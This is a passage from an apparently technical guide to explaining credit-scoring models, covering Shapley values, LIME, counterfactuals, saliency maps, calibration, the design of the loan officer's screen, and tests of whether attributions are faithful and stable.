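| Debt first | 0.27 − 0.185 = 0.085 | 0.34 − 0.27 = 0.07 |
| Employment first | 0.34 − 0.24 = 0.10 | 0.24 − 0.185 = 0.055 |
| Average | 0.0925 | 0.0625 |

The two attributions add up to 0.155, which equals 0.34 − 0.185. Lundberg and Lee call this property local accuracy. They proved that Shapley values are the only additive attributions that have it together with two other properties: an absent input has an attribution of zero, and an input's attribution never falls when its contribution grows. The proof takes v as given, but the builder has some freedom in defining it.

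With long employment and the same high debt, the applicant would have a prediction of 0.20 and would get the loan. Reading 0.0625 as the effect of longer employment wrongly puts that prediction at 0.2775, at which the lender would still refuse her. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, found this kind of misreading in published applied papers.

### Local surrogate models

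A local surrogate is a simple model that imitates a complex one in the neighbourhood of a single case. The best-known method is LIME, which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) introduced in *Why Should I Trust You?* It works in five steps:

1. Make many variations of the case by switching some of its inputs off.
2. Run the complex model on each variation.
3. Give each variation a weight that shrinks with its distance from the original case.
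4. Fit a linear model to the weighted results, using only a few inputs.
5. Show the coefficients of that linear model as the explanation.

For the applicant, switching an input off can mean replacing high debt with low, or short employment with long. That makes four variations, including the original. Suppose a variation with one change counts half as much as the original and the one with both changes counts a quarter. The weighted regression then gives

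prediction ≈ 0.033 + 0.18 · (high debt) + 0.12 · (short employment)

where each bracket is 1 if the description is true and 0 otherwise. For the applicant this comes to 0.333, slightly below the true 0.34, because a linear model cannot reproduce the interaction between the inputs. The weights matter as well. If all four variations counted equally, the coefficients would be 0.17 and 0.11. If the more distant ones counted for almost nothing, they would be close to 0.20 and 0.14.

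These figures are about twice the Shapley values because the LIME coefficients compare high debt with low debt, while the Shapley values compare this applicant with the average one. Both calculations are correct, but an officer who saw 0.18 in one tool and 0.0925 in another would need to know that the tools make different comparisons.

Lundberg and Lee showed that LIME's regression produces Shapley values if it uses one particular set of weights and matches both the average and the actual prediction exactly. This version, called Kernel SHAP, works on any model. In the example, the debt and employment steps from the average are 0.085 and 0.055, which together fall 0.015 short of the 0.155 difference between the average and actual predictions. The regression splits the shortfall equally, giving 0.0925 for debt and 0.0625 for employment.

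Ribeiro and colleagues also used LIME to examine a text classifier that sorted newsgroup posts into Christianity and atheism with 94% accuracy on held-out data. They found that it relied on words such as "Posting", which appeared in 22% of the training examples, almost all in the atheism class. The word came from the message headers and had nothing to do with either subject.

### Counterfactual search

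Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, proposed counterfactual explanations for automated decisions. Their example is a person who was refused a loan on an income of £30,000 and would have received it on £45,000. To find a counterfactual, a search looks for a changed case x′ that makes the following sum as small as possible:

λ · (f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

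Here x is the original case, x′ is the changed case, f(x′) is the model's prediction for x′, y′ is the desired prediction, and d measures the distance between the two cases. The first term penalises predictions that differ from y′, and the second penalises large changes to the case. The search repeats with increasing λ until f(x′) is close enough to y′.

The credit model has only three other combinations of inputs. With low debt and short employment, the prediction is 0.14. With high debt and long employment, it is 0.20. Both are below 0.25, so changing either input alone secures the loan, which gives two valid counterfactuals. Changing both lowers the prediction to 0.06, which also works but changes more than necessary. A letter that mentioned only debt would be true, but the applicant might conclude that her employment made no difference. Wachter and colleagues recommend offering several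 different counterfactuals in many situations.

In models with more inputs, the distance d largely determines which counterfactuals the search finds. Wachter and colleagues divide the change in each input by its typical spread in the data, measured by the median absolute deviation, and add up the results. They compared this with cruder distances on a small neural network that predicts law students' first-year grades from race, previous grades and an entrance exam. With an unscaled distance, the search produced impossible previous grades, such as −1.6. With the scaled distance, it kept previous grades the same and changed the exam score. It also changed the race of every black student in the sample to white, which is good evidence that the predictions depended on race. However, a counterfactual that leaves race unchanged is not evidence that race had no effect on the prediction.

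### Saliency maps for images

An image classifier may have a million inputs, one for each pixel's brightness, so its attributions are shown as a map laid over the image. The simplest map uses the gradient, the rate at which the score changes when a pixel changes slightly. *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (2013) is an early paper on these maps.

The credit model can illustrate the arithmetic if debt (d) and shortness of employment (e) run smoothly from 0 to 1:

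prediction = 0.06 + 0.14d + 0.08e + 0.06de

This reproduces all four predictions in the table. At the applicant's position, where both inputs are 1, the gradient is 0.14 + 0.06 = 0.20 for debt and 0.08 + 0.06 = 0.14 for employment. In deep networks, an important input can have a gradient close to zero because the score has already levelled off. *Trustworthy AI in Digital Health* (2026) describes how Integrated Gradients addresses this by following a straight line from a baseline input to the actual one and accumulating the gradients along the way. From a baseline of low debt and long employment, the average gradients are 0.17 for debt and 0.11 for employment. They add up to 0.28, the difference between the applicant's prediction of 0.34 and the baseline's 0.06.

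*Grad-CAM* (2016) introduced a coarser method for networks that process images in convolutional layers. The last such layer holds a stack of small grids, each recording where some pattern appears in the image. Grad-CAM uses gradients to measure how strongly each grid affects the score for, say, "tumour". It then adds the grids together, weighted by those strengths, keeps the positive values and stretches the result over the image as a heat map.

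The baseline matters for images too. Sarpong and Commey advise against an all-black baseline and prefer a blurred or average image. In Integrated Gradients, a pixel that equals its baseline gets no attribution, so a black baseline would leave a dark area unmarked even if it were the sign of a collapsed lung. A map also shows a location but not a reason, so the radiologist still has to work out what the network found there. *Do Saliency Maps Fail Dense Breasts?* (2026) warns that a map can mark the lesion while the classifier relies on something else.

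### What the builder must record

Two competent teams can compute different attributions for the same applicant from the same model. Sarpong and Commey therefore propose a ten-item reporting checklist, which is not an agreed standard. Their sample entry for a credit model lists 14 inputs, 1,000 background cases from the training data and a correlation of 0.71 between income and debt-to-income ratio. Four choices matter most for a lender.

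The first is the background data. The whole population suits the question "why is her risk above average?", while approved applicants suit the question "why did she not get a loan when others did?" *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models* (2026) takes the latter approach and compares refused applicants with people whose scores passed. The choice changes the figures considerably (rounded here):

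| Background data | Average prediction | Debt | Employment |
|---|---|---|---|
| All four combinations | 0.185 | 0.0925 | 0.0625 |
| The three approved combinations | 0.133 | 0.123 | 0.083 |
| Low debt and long employment only | 0.06 | 0.17 | 0.11 |

Every row adds up correctly, but *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models* points out that an exact sum does not establish that the right comparison was made.

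The treatment of correlated inputs is harder to explain and easier to overlook. Suppose 40% of the background cases have high debt and short employment, 40% have low debt and long employment, and the other two combinations make up 10% each. The average prediction is now 0.194. To compute v for debt alone, the software has to fill in a value for the applicant's employment. The interventional method draws it from the whole background, where half the people have short employment. The conditional method draws it only from people with high debt, of whom 80% have short employment.

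Path-dependent SHAP, a third method for tree models, takes its averages from the training counts stored in the tree. Wettenstein, Mitchell and Yu (2026), in *Quadrature-TreeSHAP*, describe it as the most widely used in practice, and note that it can explain equivalent trees differently. The credit model shows how serious this can be. A tree can ask about debt first or employment first and give identical predictions either way:

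| Method | Debt | Employment |
|---|---|---|
| Interventional | 0.088 | 0.058 |
| Conditional | 0.079 | 0.067 |
| Path-dependent, tree asks about debt first | 0.109 | 0.037 |
| Path-dependent, tree asks about employment first | 0.058 | 0.088 |

All four rows add up to 0.146, the difference between 0.34 and 0.194. But with the path-dependent method, the main reason for the refusal depends on how the training software happened to arrange the tree.

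Researchers disagree about the other two methods. In *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) argue that the choice depends on the application, and found that different methods worked better for credit risk and for biological discovery. The conditional method can credit an input that the model ignores. *Manifold Restricted Interventional Shapley Values* (2023) gives an example in which the model takes two yes/no inputs and returns the first. If the two inputs agree 90% of the time and both are 1, the conditional method gives the second input 0.2 of the 0.5 to be shared out, and the interventional method gives it nothing. However, the interventional method runs the model on combinations of inputs that rarely occur, where the model has to extrapolate (*Causal Analysis of Shapley Values*, 2024).

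The interventional method is the better default for an overseer or an applicant, because they want to know what the model did with the data. Sarpong and Commey also recommend it as the default for tree models. The conditional method is useful to a data team looking for proxies, for example when a model without access to nationality may be inferring it from postcode.

When the software estimates an average from a sample instead of computing it in full, the error depends on the sample size. If it draws 100 background cases at random from the original equal mix, its estimate of debt's attribution, whose true value is 0.0925, has a standard error of about 0.009. With 1,000 cases, the standard error falls to about 0.003. *An empirical study of the effect of background data size* (2022) found steadier attributions with larger samples and recommends using as many cases as is practical, though it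 tested only one dataset and one model. Methods that also sample the subsets S add further error. The software package *shapr* (2025) draws more subsets until the estimated error falls below a chosen threshold. The builder should record the number of cases and subsets, the random seed and the remaining error.

Finally, the builder must decide which counterfactual changes are feasible. *Diverse and Plausible Algorithmic Recourse via Tractable Recourse Distributions* (2026) requires a feasible counterfactual to leave fixed attributes unchanged, change others only in the permitted direction and respect causal relations. Place of birth is fixed, for example, and age can only increase. A record for the credit model might state that debt can change within months, but length of employment only by waiting. Both counterfactuals are valid for the applicant, but she can act now only on the one about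 debt.

Lowering her debt would also leave her a bigger margin, putting her 0.11 below the threshold, compared with 0.05 for long employment. If the lender retrained its model while she was still following the advice about employment, and all predictions rose by 0.06, long employment would no longer put her below the threshold.

Restrictions can leave the search with no results. *From Explaining to Enabling* (2026), which studies insurance pricing, looks for suggestions among past customers who share the person's fixed attributes. If it finds none, it accepts customers who share as many of those attributes as possible. The resulting suggestion might include a change the person cannot make, so a lender would do better to tell her that it found no feasible change. Even a feasible counterfactual shows people what needs to change but not how to change it, a distinction that *Effort-Centric Fairness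 in Lending Decisions* (2026) takes from earlier work on causal reasoning. For example, paying off the debt with a new loan from a relative might change the model's prediction without making default less likely.

### Computing costs

The Shapley formula uses every subset of the inputs. Two inputs have 4 subsets, 14 have 16,384 and 30 have more than a billion. With 14 inputs and 1,000 background cases, a direct calculation for one applicant takes about 16 million runs of the model. Grouping inputs reduces the number of runs. *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models* uses six groups, which need 64 runs for each background case, but a score for a group such as revolving credit does not show whether the balance was too high or the limit too low.

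Tree models allow a shortcut, which matters because lenders often use ensembles of hundreds of small decision trees. Reaching a leaf depends only on the inputs tested along the way, so most subsets lead to the same result. TreeSHAP, described in *Consistent Individualized Feature Attribution for Tree Ensembles* (2018), sends all the subsets down the tree together and tracks the share that reaches each leaf. If the ensemble's score is the sum of its trees' scores, each input's attribution is the sum of its attributions in the individual trees.

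According to *Explainable AI for Trees* (2019), the worst-case running time falls from T · L · M · 2ᴹ to T · L · D², where T is the number of trees, L the number of leaves, M the number of inputs and D the maximum depth. For 14 inputs and a depth of 6, M · 2ᴹ is about 229,000 and D² is 36.

Exact Shapley values can be computed in reasonable time only in certain cases, which Marzouk, Bassan and colleagues (2025) worked out in *On the Computational Tractability of the (Many) Shapley Values*. When the background is a finite dataset, interventional values are feasible for single trees and for ensembles that add up numerical scores. Conditional values are NP-hard even for a single tree, so no known algorithm avoids exponential running time in the worst case. Exact values are also hard to compute for neural networks and for ensembles whose trees vote on a class.

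In credit models, boosted classifiers usually add up their trees' outputs in log-odds, the logarithm of p / (1 − p), and convert the total to a probability at the end, so the exact attributions are also in log-odds. For the applicant, they would be about 0.60 for debt and 0.39 for employment, which few loan officers could interpret. The builder should record which scale the explanation uses and show it on the screen.

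Under these conditions, the values take little time to compute. Wettenstein and colleagues timed the calculation of path-dependent values for 1,000 cases on an ordinary processor, using census data with 14 inputs. For an ensemble of 10 shallow trees, the older TreeSHAP took 0.004 seconds and their method took 0.002. For 1,000 deep trees, the times were 7.8 and 1.3 seconds. The developers of XGBoost, a widely used library for such models, have merged the new method. Interventional values can take much longer because they use an explicit set of background cases.

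Other models require sampling. Kernel SHAP with 1,024 subsets and 100 background cases needs about 100,000 model runs for one explanation. *Provably Accurate Shapley Value Estimation via Leverage Score Sampling* (2024) presents a better way to choose the subsets, which guarantees a certain accuracy with a number of runs that grows only slightly faster than the number of inputs. In 2016, Ribeiro and colleagues used LIME with 5,000 variations to explain a prediction from a forest of 1,000 trees in under 3 seconds on a laptop. Explaining a prediction from a large image network took about 10 minutes. Current hardware is much faster, but image networks still take longer to explain. Grad-CAM is fast because it needs only one forward and one backward pass through the network, whereas Integrated Gradients repeats the calculation at every step along its path, 200 times in Sarpong and Commey's example.

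A lender with a tree model can therefore compute the attribution as it makes each decision and store it with the inputs, output and model version.

### What belongs on the overseer's screen

An attribution explains how the model reached 0.34, but not how far the loan officer should trust that figure. The first addition is a calibrated probability. A model is calibrated if, for example, about 34% of the applicants it gives a 34% probability of default do default. The screen can then show that of 100 applicants with this score, about 34 default and 66 repay. Many officers may be surprised that most of the people they refuse at this score would have repaid.

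Calibration needs its own test, because attributions can look normal when the probabilities are wrong. Model builders often add artificial defaulters to the training data, since real ones are rare. *The Hidden Cost of Resampling* (2026) found that this distorted the probabilities predicted by tree ensembles. On one credit dataset, however, the SHAP ranking of the inputs hardly changed (rank correlation of 0.96). Simple rescaling after training can correct the probabilities.

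Even a calibrated probability is an estimate, and it is less certain where data are scarce. The Venn-Abers method, which *Classifier Calibration at Scale* (2026) describes, can show this uncertainty by producing a lower and an upper probability for each case. If the applicant's range is 0.30 to 0.39, all of it is above the threshold of 0.25. If the range is 0.21 to 0.48, it includes the threshold, so the model's output is inconclusive and the officer's own judgement should count for more.

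Conformal prediction instead gives a set of possible outcomes that contains the true one with a chosen frequency, such as 85%. Suppose the four probabilities in the credit model are perfectly calibrated and the four combinations are equally common. The method then returns "repay or default" for the applicant's combination and "repay" for the other three. These sets are right 90% of the time on average, but only 80% of the time for people with high debt and long employment. *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* (Hullman, Wu and colleagues, 2025) notes that applied papers occasionally mistake the average for a guarantee about the individual case, and that a set does not indicate which of its outcomes is more likely.

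For a yes-or-no decision such as a loan, a calibrated probability with a range is more informative than a conformal set, which is better suited to choices among many options, such as diagnoses. *Conformal Prediction Sets Improve Human Decision Making* (Cresswell, Sui and colleagues, 2024) reports a preregistered randomised trial in which people were more accurate with conformal sets than with fixed-size sets that had the same coverage.

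People's responses to displays of uncertainty are less predictable. *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling* (2026) found that forecasts with a visible range made expert users less confident in their decisions, and that confidence was not significantly related to performance. In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026), an experiment with advice from language models, marking uncertainty word by word made people agree with the advice more often but did not help them find errors. More detail may not improve a display, so a lender should test its display on its own officers.

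The screen also needs a warning when a case is unlike the training data. The model returns 0.20 for high debt and long employment whether it learned from 10,000 such people or from three, and the attribution looks equally tidy either way. Calibration does not protect against this, because it only describes cases like those used to measure it. With two yes/no inputs, the software can count the matching training records. With more inputs, it can measure the distance from the applicant to the nearest training records and warn the officer if that distance is greater than for, say, 99% of past applicants. *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (2026), which turns Article 14 into questions for builders, asks whether the system can withhold its output when the input does not fit the target population. Withholding the output is safer if an officer under time pressure is likely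 to click past a warning.

For the applicant, the complete screen might look like this, with an invented range and record count:

| Element | Content |
|---|---|
| Recommendation | Refuse: 34% risk of default, limit 25% |
| Meaning | Of 100 applicants with this score, about 34 default and 66 repay |
| Uncertainty | Likely range 30% to 39%, all above the limit |
| Main reasons, compared with the average applicant (18.5%) | High debt: +9.25 points; short employment: +6.25 points |
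| Similarity to training data | Normal: 9,800 similar records |
| Not considered by the model | Everything except debt and length of employment |
| Action | Accept, override or refer to a colleague, with a reason |

The row on information the model did not use may be the most useful to an officer who knows something about the applicant that is not in the data. The override button should take no more effort to use than the accept button. *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (2026) observes that Article 14 requires a person who can override the system, not merely one who is present.

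A reviewer with hundreds of cases needs more than a good screen for each one. Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025), in *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, gave psychologists and computer scientists 20 minutes to check an AI system's grading of two exercises with 41 answers each. Many tried to check every answer and found this ineffective and frustrating. Participants were happier with strategies such as concentrating on borderline grades or on the system's known weaknesses. The signals on the loan officer's screen can also be used to sort her queue, so that she starts with the cases whose range crosses 25% or which have few similar records.

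## Checking whether an explanation is true of the model

A lender that shows attributions to its loan officers needs to know whether they are true. This involves three separate questions: whether the explanation is faithful, meaning that it describes what the model computed; whether it is stable, meaning that the same case gets the same explanation when someone repeats the calculation; and whether the model is right about who will default.

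An explanation can be faithful to a wrong model. Suppose short employment has stopped predicting default, and 20% of people with high debt now default however long they have been in work. The credit model still predicts 0.34 for the applicant, so the lender refuses her although her true risk is below the threshold of 0.25. With the original background data, the attributions are still 0.0925 for debt and 0.0625 for short employment. Both figures describe the model correctly, so the lender can find the mistake only by comparing predictions with repayments.

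An explanation can also be stable without being faithful. A tool that printed "high debt" for every applicant would never change its answer. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) describes replacing an image classifier's trained weights with random ones, layer by layer. From the second or third layer onward, a measure of unfaithfulness rose significantly, but a measure of how much the explanations react to small changes in the image stayed almost the same.

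*When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (2025) points out that a perfectly faithful explanation may add nothing to the prediction. For example, "The model recommended refusal because the predicted risk was above 25%" is true but tells the officer nothing new.

### Same model, same applicant, opposite order

The choice of background data affects the size of the attributions, and it can also reverse their order. Suppose the lender compares the applicant with borrowers it approved in the past. Of these, 10% have short employment and half have high debt, and the two are independent. So 5% have the applicant's own combination, perhaps because officers overrode the model. The average prediction for this group is

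0.05 · 0.34 + 0.45 · 0.20 + 0.05 · 0.14 + 0.45 · 0.06 = 0.141

With only the applicant's debt revealed, the average is 0.1 · 0.34 + 0.9 · 0.20 = 0.214. With only her employment revealed, it is 0.5 · 0.34 + 0.5 · 0.14 = 0.24.

| Order | Debt adds | Employment adds |
|---|---|---|
| Debt first | 0.214 − 0.141 = 0.073 | 0.34 − 0.214 = 0.126 |
| Employment first | 0.34 − 0.24 = 0.10 | 0.24 − 0.141 = 0.099 |
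| Average | 0.0865 | 0.1125 |

Short employment is now the main reason for the refusal, although neither the model nor the applicant has changed. Its attribution is larger than that of high debt because short employment is rare among approved borrowers, while half of them have high debt. If half the background cases have high debt, short employment overtakes high debt as the main reason once fewer than about 29% of the cases have short employment.

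The two charts can differ and both be correct. The original divides the gap between the applicant and an equal mix of all four combinations, while the new one divides the gap between her and the people the lender accepted. Neither shows which change would reduce her predicted risk more, but the counterfactuals showed that it is lowering her debt. A reviewer should treat both inputs as reasons for the refusal and should not base an override on which ranks first. If the order changes across thousands of cases overnight, the reviewer should check whether someone has replaced the background file before suspecting the model.

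*Do not explain without context* (2021) made a similar comparison on credit scoring data. It explained one applicant's score against all applicants, against defaulters and against people who repaid, and the importance of the inputs differed each time. *RelShap* (2026) considers the choice of reference data negligible as long as the data have the same distribution as the training data. The two findings are compatible because approved borrowers are a selected group that will usually differ from the applicants in the training data.

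American credit rules allow either kind of comparison. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) describes two example methods from the official commentary on refusal notices. A creditor can compare the applicant with people at or slightly above the passing score, or with all applicants. Shanklin and her colleagues prefer a comparison close to the threshold, because the notice has to explain why the creditor refused the application instead of approving it. That is a good reason, and it applies equally to a refusal letter in Europe. The AI Act doesn't name a comparison group, so the provider should state its choice next to the chart.

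### What the impossibility theorem rules out

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proved that attributions may be no better than random guessing for predicting how a model's output will change when an input changes. People often use them this way. If debt has a positive attribution, they expect less debt to lower the risk, and if an input has an attribution of zero, they assume it makes no difference.

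Their theorem covers every attribution method that is complete and linear. A method is complete, or locally accurate, if its attributions add up to the difference between the prediction and the average prediction. It is linear if, when the model is a sum of separate functions, one for each input, an input's attribution depends only on its own function. Shapley values and Integrated Gradients have both properties.

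For example, two models might each predict risk by adding separate contributions from income and other inputs. In both, income contributes 0.10 at the applicant's income of €30,000 and 0.10 on average over the background data, so any complete and linear method gives income an attribution of zero. But another €1,000 of income lowers the predicted risk by 0.02 in one model and raises it by 0.02 in the other. The attribution is the same in both because it compares income's contribution at €30,000 with the background average, whereas the advice to the applicant depends on how the risk changes near €30,000.

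The theorem generalises this under two assumptions:

- The input can vary continuously around the case, and some of the background data lie outside the range the user is asking about.
- The family of possible models is flexible enough to behave in one way near the case and differently elsewhere, as neural networks can.

The family then contains a model for every combination of behaviour near the applicant and attribution. Suppose a user tries to infer from the attribution whether the risk rises or falls with income. The probability of a correct answer for the worst-case rising model and that for the worst-case falling model add up to at most 1, which is the total from flipping a coin.

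Worst cases may be rare among models that people train in practice, so Bilodeau and colleagues also ran experiments on five tabular and three image datasets. They trained ten neural networks on each and examined 20 test cases. They used the attributions to infer whether an input should go up or down, and whether the output was sensitive to it. SHAP and Integrated Gradients were close to random guessing in almost all the experiments. Plain gradients, LIME and SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over noisy copies of the input, did much better on some tabular tasks. Every method was close to random guessing on images.

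All these models were neural networks, and the theorem's second assumption refers to piecewise linear functions, whereas tree ensembles produce step functions. However, the income example works just as well with steps, so these differences should not reassure a lender that uses a tree model.

More recent evidence supports this. *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) compared attributions for 116 features inside a language model with the effects of changing those features. For a linear model built on the features, larger attributions were weakly correlated with larger effects (0.26). The direction of the attributions was not significantly related to the direction of the effects.

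Despite the theorem, the standard methods recover a linear model's behaviour exactly, and the gradient is reliable for very small changes. For larger changes, the user can run the model on changed inputs. Bilodeau and colleagues calculate that about 20,000 runs are enough to detect, with over 90% probability and no false alarms, whether a 5% change in ten inputs moves the output by more than 1%. This assumes a limit on how steeply the output can change. Four runs are enough to answer every such question about the two-input credit model.

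Grouping inputs can also help. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) shows that attributions to single inputs fail even for very simple functions when one group of inputs is correlated, and that attributions to groups can succeed.

### Randomising the model

No single test establishes faithfulness, so a provider needs several that catch different faults. The easiest first test is to destroy what the model has learned and see whether the explanations change. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (*Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, 2018) did this with image classifiers, including a large network trained on everyday photographs. They replaced the weights with random values, layer by layer from the output back towards the input, and compared each new saliency map with the original.

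Plain gradients and Grad-CAM passed, because their maps changed as more of the network was made random. Guided backpropagation, a variant of the gradient that discards negative values while passing back through the network, produced almost the same map no matter how much of the network was random. Integrated Gradients gave a mixed result. Its maps still showed the outline of the bird in the photograph after several blocks of layers were random, but the pattern of positive and negative values disappeared almost at once.

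In a second test, Adebayo and colleagues shuffled the training labels and trained the networks until they had memorised more than 95% of them. Guided backpropagation still highlighted plausible parts of handwritten digits, though the networks had learned nothing general about digits. The maps that failed resembled the output of an edge detector, which uses no model. A radiologist who sees a lung outlined on such a map may therefore be looking at a property of the image rather than evidence of how the model reached its output.

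A lender can run the same test by retraining its model on shuffled repayment records. The attributions should become small and lose any consistent order. If "high debt" still ranks first in every explanation with a large value, the tool is not describing the model.

Passing this test is weak evidence, because an explanation can change with the model and still be wrong about it. Whether a method fails can also depend on the task. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) used images with several objects, only one of which determined the label, and found that guided backpropagation also passed. The paper still accepts that an explanation should depend on the model. Researchers routinely use the test, for example on a new kind of image classifier in *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025).

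### Altering the highest-ranked inputs

A more direct test changes the inputs that the explanation ranks highest and measures how much the prediction changes. If the explanation is faithful, the prediction should change more than when the tester changes lower-ranked inputs. A common version removes the top-ranked inputs, and another keeps only those.

The tester has to put something in place of a removed input, and that choice can decide the result. For the applicant, whose prediction is 0.34, there are at least three reasonable options:

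| Replacement value | Fall when debt changes | Fall when employment changes |
|---|---|---|
| The opposite value | 0.20 | 0.14 |
| Average over the equal mix | 0.10 | 0.07 |
| Average over approved borrowers | 0.10 | 0.126 |

The explanation that puts debt first scores better under the first two options, and the one that puts employment first scores better under the third. *Back to the Baseline* (2025) shows the same effect for image classifiers, where the ranking of explanation methods depends heavily on what replaces the removed pixels. A provider that reports a good score on this test should therefore also report the replacement values.

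The altered inputs may also be unrealistic. If the tester replaces a low income with a high one but leaves a very small rent unchanged, the training data may have included no such person, and the output then reflects how the model extrapolates. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) addresses this in its definition of faithfulness, which requires that the attribution predict the effect of the alterations and that the model have been trained on such alterations. Few credit models meet the second condition. The tester can instead remove the inputs and retrain, but this tests a different model from the one in use.

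Even with realistic replacements, removing the named inputs and keeping only the named inputs can give opposite results. In an example from Shanklin and colleagues, four factors raise an applicant's score, measured in log-odds. A short credit history and heavy use of existing credit add 4 points, but only when they occur together. Late payments add 3 points and recent credit inquiries add 2.5, each independently. Shapley values assign 2 points each to short history and heavy credit use, so a notice with room for two reasons lists late payments and inquiries.

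A second notice could name the short history and late payments. Removing the two factors each notice names lowers the score by 5.5 points for the first notice and 7 for the second, so the second looks more faithful. Keeping only the named factors preserves 5.5 points for the first notice but 3 for the second, because a short history adds nothing without heavy credit use, so the first looks more faithful on this test.

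The results conflict because they test different statements. Removing factors tests "without these problems, the risk would have been much lower", while keeping them tests "these problems alone account for much of the risk". An applicant who wants to correct an error in her file needs the first test. In this example, correcting the credit history alone would lower the score by 4 points, more than correcting either factor in the Shapley notice.

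Vendors may offer a test of whether the attributions add up to the right total, but it is of no use here because, as Sarpong and Commey note, complete methods pass it automatically.

### Repeating the calculation

To test stability, the provider keeps the model and the case fixed and repeats the explanation with new random seeds. *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* (Hwang, Lee and colleagues, 2026) applied this test to four tabular datasets, with five seeds and 100 background cases. For a neural network on a dataset of 45,000 credit records, the top-ranked input differed in 42.9% of comparisons between two runs. A better way of choosing the background cases reduced this to 32.0%. On a credit dataset of 988 records, the same input ranked first in about 96% of runs.

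The size of the gaps between attributions probably explains much of this. In the two-input example with an equal mix, debt leads employment by 0.03. With 100 random background cases, the standard error of that lead is about 0.012, so the order reverses in fewer than 1% of runs. If the lead were 0.005 with the same standard error, the order would reverse in about a third of runs. A tool could display reasons this close together as tied.

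The result of a stability test also depends on the measure used. Hwang and colleagues found almost no instability when they measured the numerical distance between explanations, but tiny changes in value can reorder the top of a list. Officers read the list, so the provider should count how often the first reason and the top three change. An explanation can be unstable even when the prediction is confident.

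Using more background cases usually makes explanations more stable. In *An empirical study of the effect of background data size*, the variance of the values for age fell from 153 with 100 cases to 11 with 1,000. Summarising the background data by a few cluster centres also made repeated runs agree in Hwang and colleagues' experiments, but the explanations were less accurate. On the large credit dataset, between 78% and 90% of them differed substantially in their top three inputs from explanations based on the full training data.

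Retraining is a separate source of instability, and more computing does not always cure it. Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, proved with computer-checked proofs that no ranking of correlated inputs can have all three of these properties:

- It is faithful to each trained model.
- It stays the same across retrained models.
- It ranks every pair of inputs.

When two inputs, such as income and debt-to-income ratio, carry similar information, training can produce one good model that relies more on the first and another that relies more on the second. A ranking that stays the same for both models must be wrong about one of them, unless it ranks the two inputs as tied. In a survey of 77 public datasets, 68% had rankings that were unstable across such models.

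Caraker and colleagues recommend averaging the attributions of at least 25 retrained models, which reduces reversals to below 1% and shows interchangeable inputs as tied. The average suits a general statement in the documentation about what drives default, but not a letter to an applicant, because only one of those models assessed her and the Court of Justice requires an explanation of the procedure "actually applied". She needs an explanation of that one model that stays stable when the explanation tool is rerun with different seeds. The provider should still warn deployers that the main reasons may change after an update even if accuracy does not.

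### Comparing methods

Many practitioners run several explanation methods and look for agreement. For *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) interviewed 25 data scientists. Of these, 22 almost always used more than one method, and 21 had often found that the methods disagreed. The data scientists cared most about whether the top inputs, their order and the direction of their effects matched.

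Krishna and her colleagues then compared six methods on four datasets of criminal records, loans, news articles and photographs. For a neural network trained on the criminal records, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods ranked the inputs in partly opposite orders (a negative rank correlation) for several defendants. For news articles, most pairs agreed on the rank of fewer than 10% of the 11 most important words. On photographs, LIME and Kernel SHAP agreed closely when they scored patches of the image (a rank correlation of 0.90). Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad, which score single pixels, had almost no correlation (0.001).

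Another study asked 25 people to choose between conflicting explanations. They often preferred a method because of its theory, its publication date, or a result that matched their intuition. Fourteen participants had encountered such conflicts in their own work. Seven used personal rules of thumb, five had no way to resolve them, and only two proposed measuring faithfulness. These groups are small, but choosing the explanation that matches intuition is particularly bad for oversight because it hides cases where the model relies on something unexpected.

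Some of the disagreement is harmless because the methods measure different things. Krishna and colleagues found that plain gradients consistently agreed with SmoothGrad, and Integrated Gradients with the gradient multiplied by the input, while methods from different pairs disagreed. The first pair measures how sensitive the output is to an input, and the second also takes the input's value into account. A provider should therefore compare only methods that measure the same thing and use the same background data.

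Agreement between explanation methods is also weak evidence that an explanation is true of the model. In the income example, Shapley values and Integrated Gradients both give zero for both models, so their agreement would only make the error more convincing. Developers can also train a model so that explanation methods agree about it, as *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes. Disagreement is most useful for choosing which cases to check directly, by changing the disputed input and running the model again.

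### Models whose reasons are known

The tests so far have no correct answer to compare explanations with. *XAI-Units* (2025) notes that most measures therefore show only how one method performs relative to others. It offers unit tests for attribution methods, like those programmers write for software.

A lender can easily build such a test by writing a scoring rule by hand, adding an input that the rule ignores, such as postcode, and checking that the tool gives postcode zero. The conditional method would fail this check if postcode were correlated with an input the rule uses, such as income, and the lender would find this out before an officer reads the chart. The lender can also train a generalised additive model on its real data. For each applicant, an input's interventional Shapley value should then equal the height of that input's curve at the applicant's value minus the curve's average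 height over the background data. Any difference is an error in the tool or its settings.

Only this test gives an absolute measure of error, but its result applies only to the test model. A tool that explains a sum of curves exactly may still fail on a network with many interactions, so the test models should include interactions and correlated inputs like those in the real model.

### Narrow questions

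*Rethinking Explainable Machine Learning as Applied Statistics* (Bordt, Raidl and von Luxburg, 2024) defends attributions by treating explanations as statistics of complicated functions, comparable to the mean of a dataset. A mean cannot describe a whole distribution, but it is useful to someone who knows what it measures. On this view, the mistake is using an attribution without stating the question it answers.

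The defence is convincing for questions like these:

- How do debt and employment share the gap between this applicant and the average approved borrower?
- Does the model use postcode at all?
- Which of 10,000 refusals have unusual reasons and deserve a closer look?

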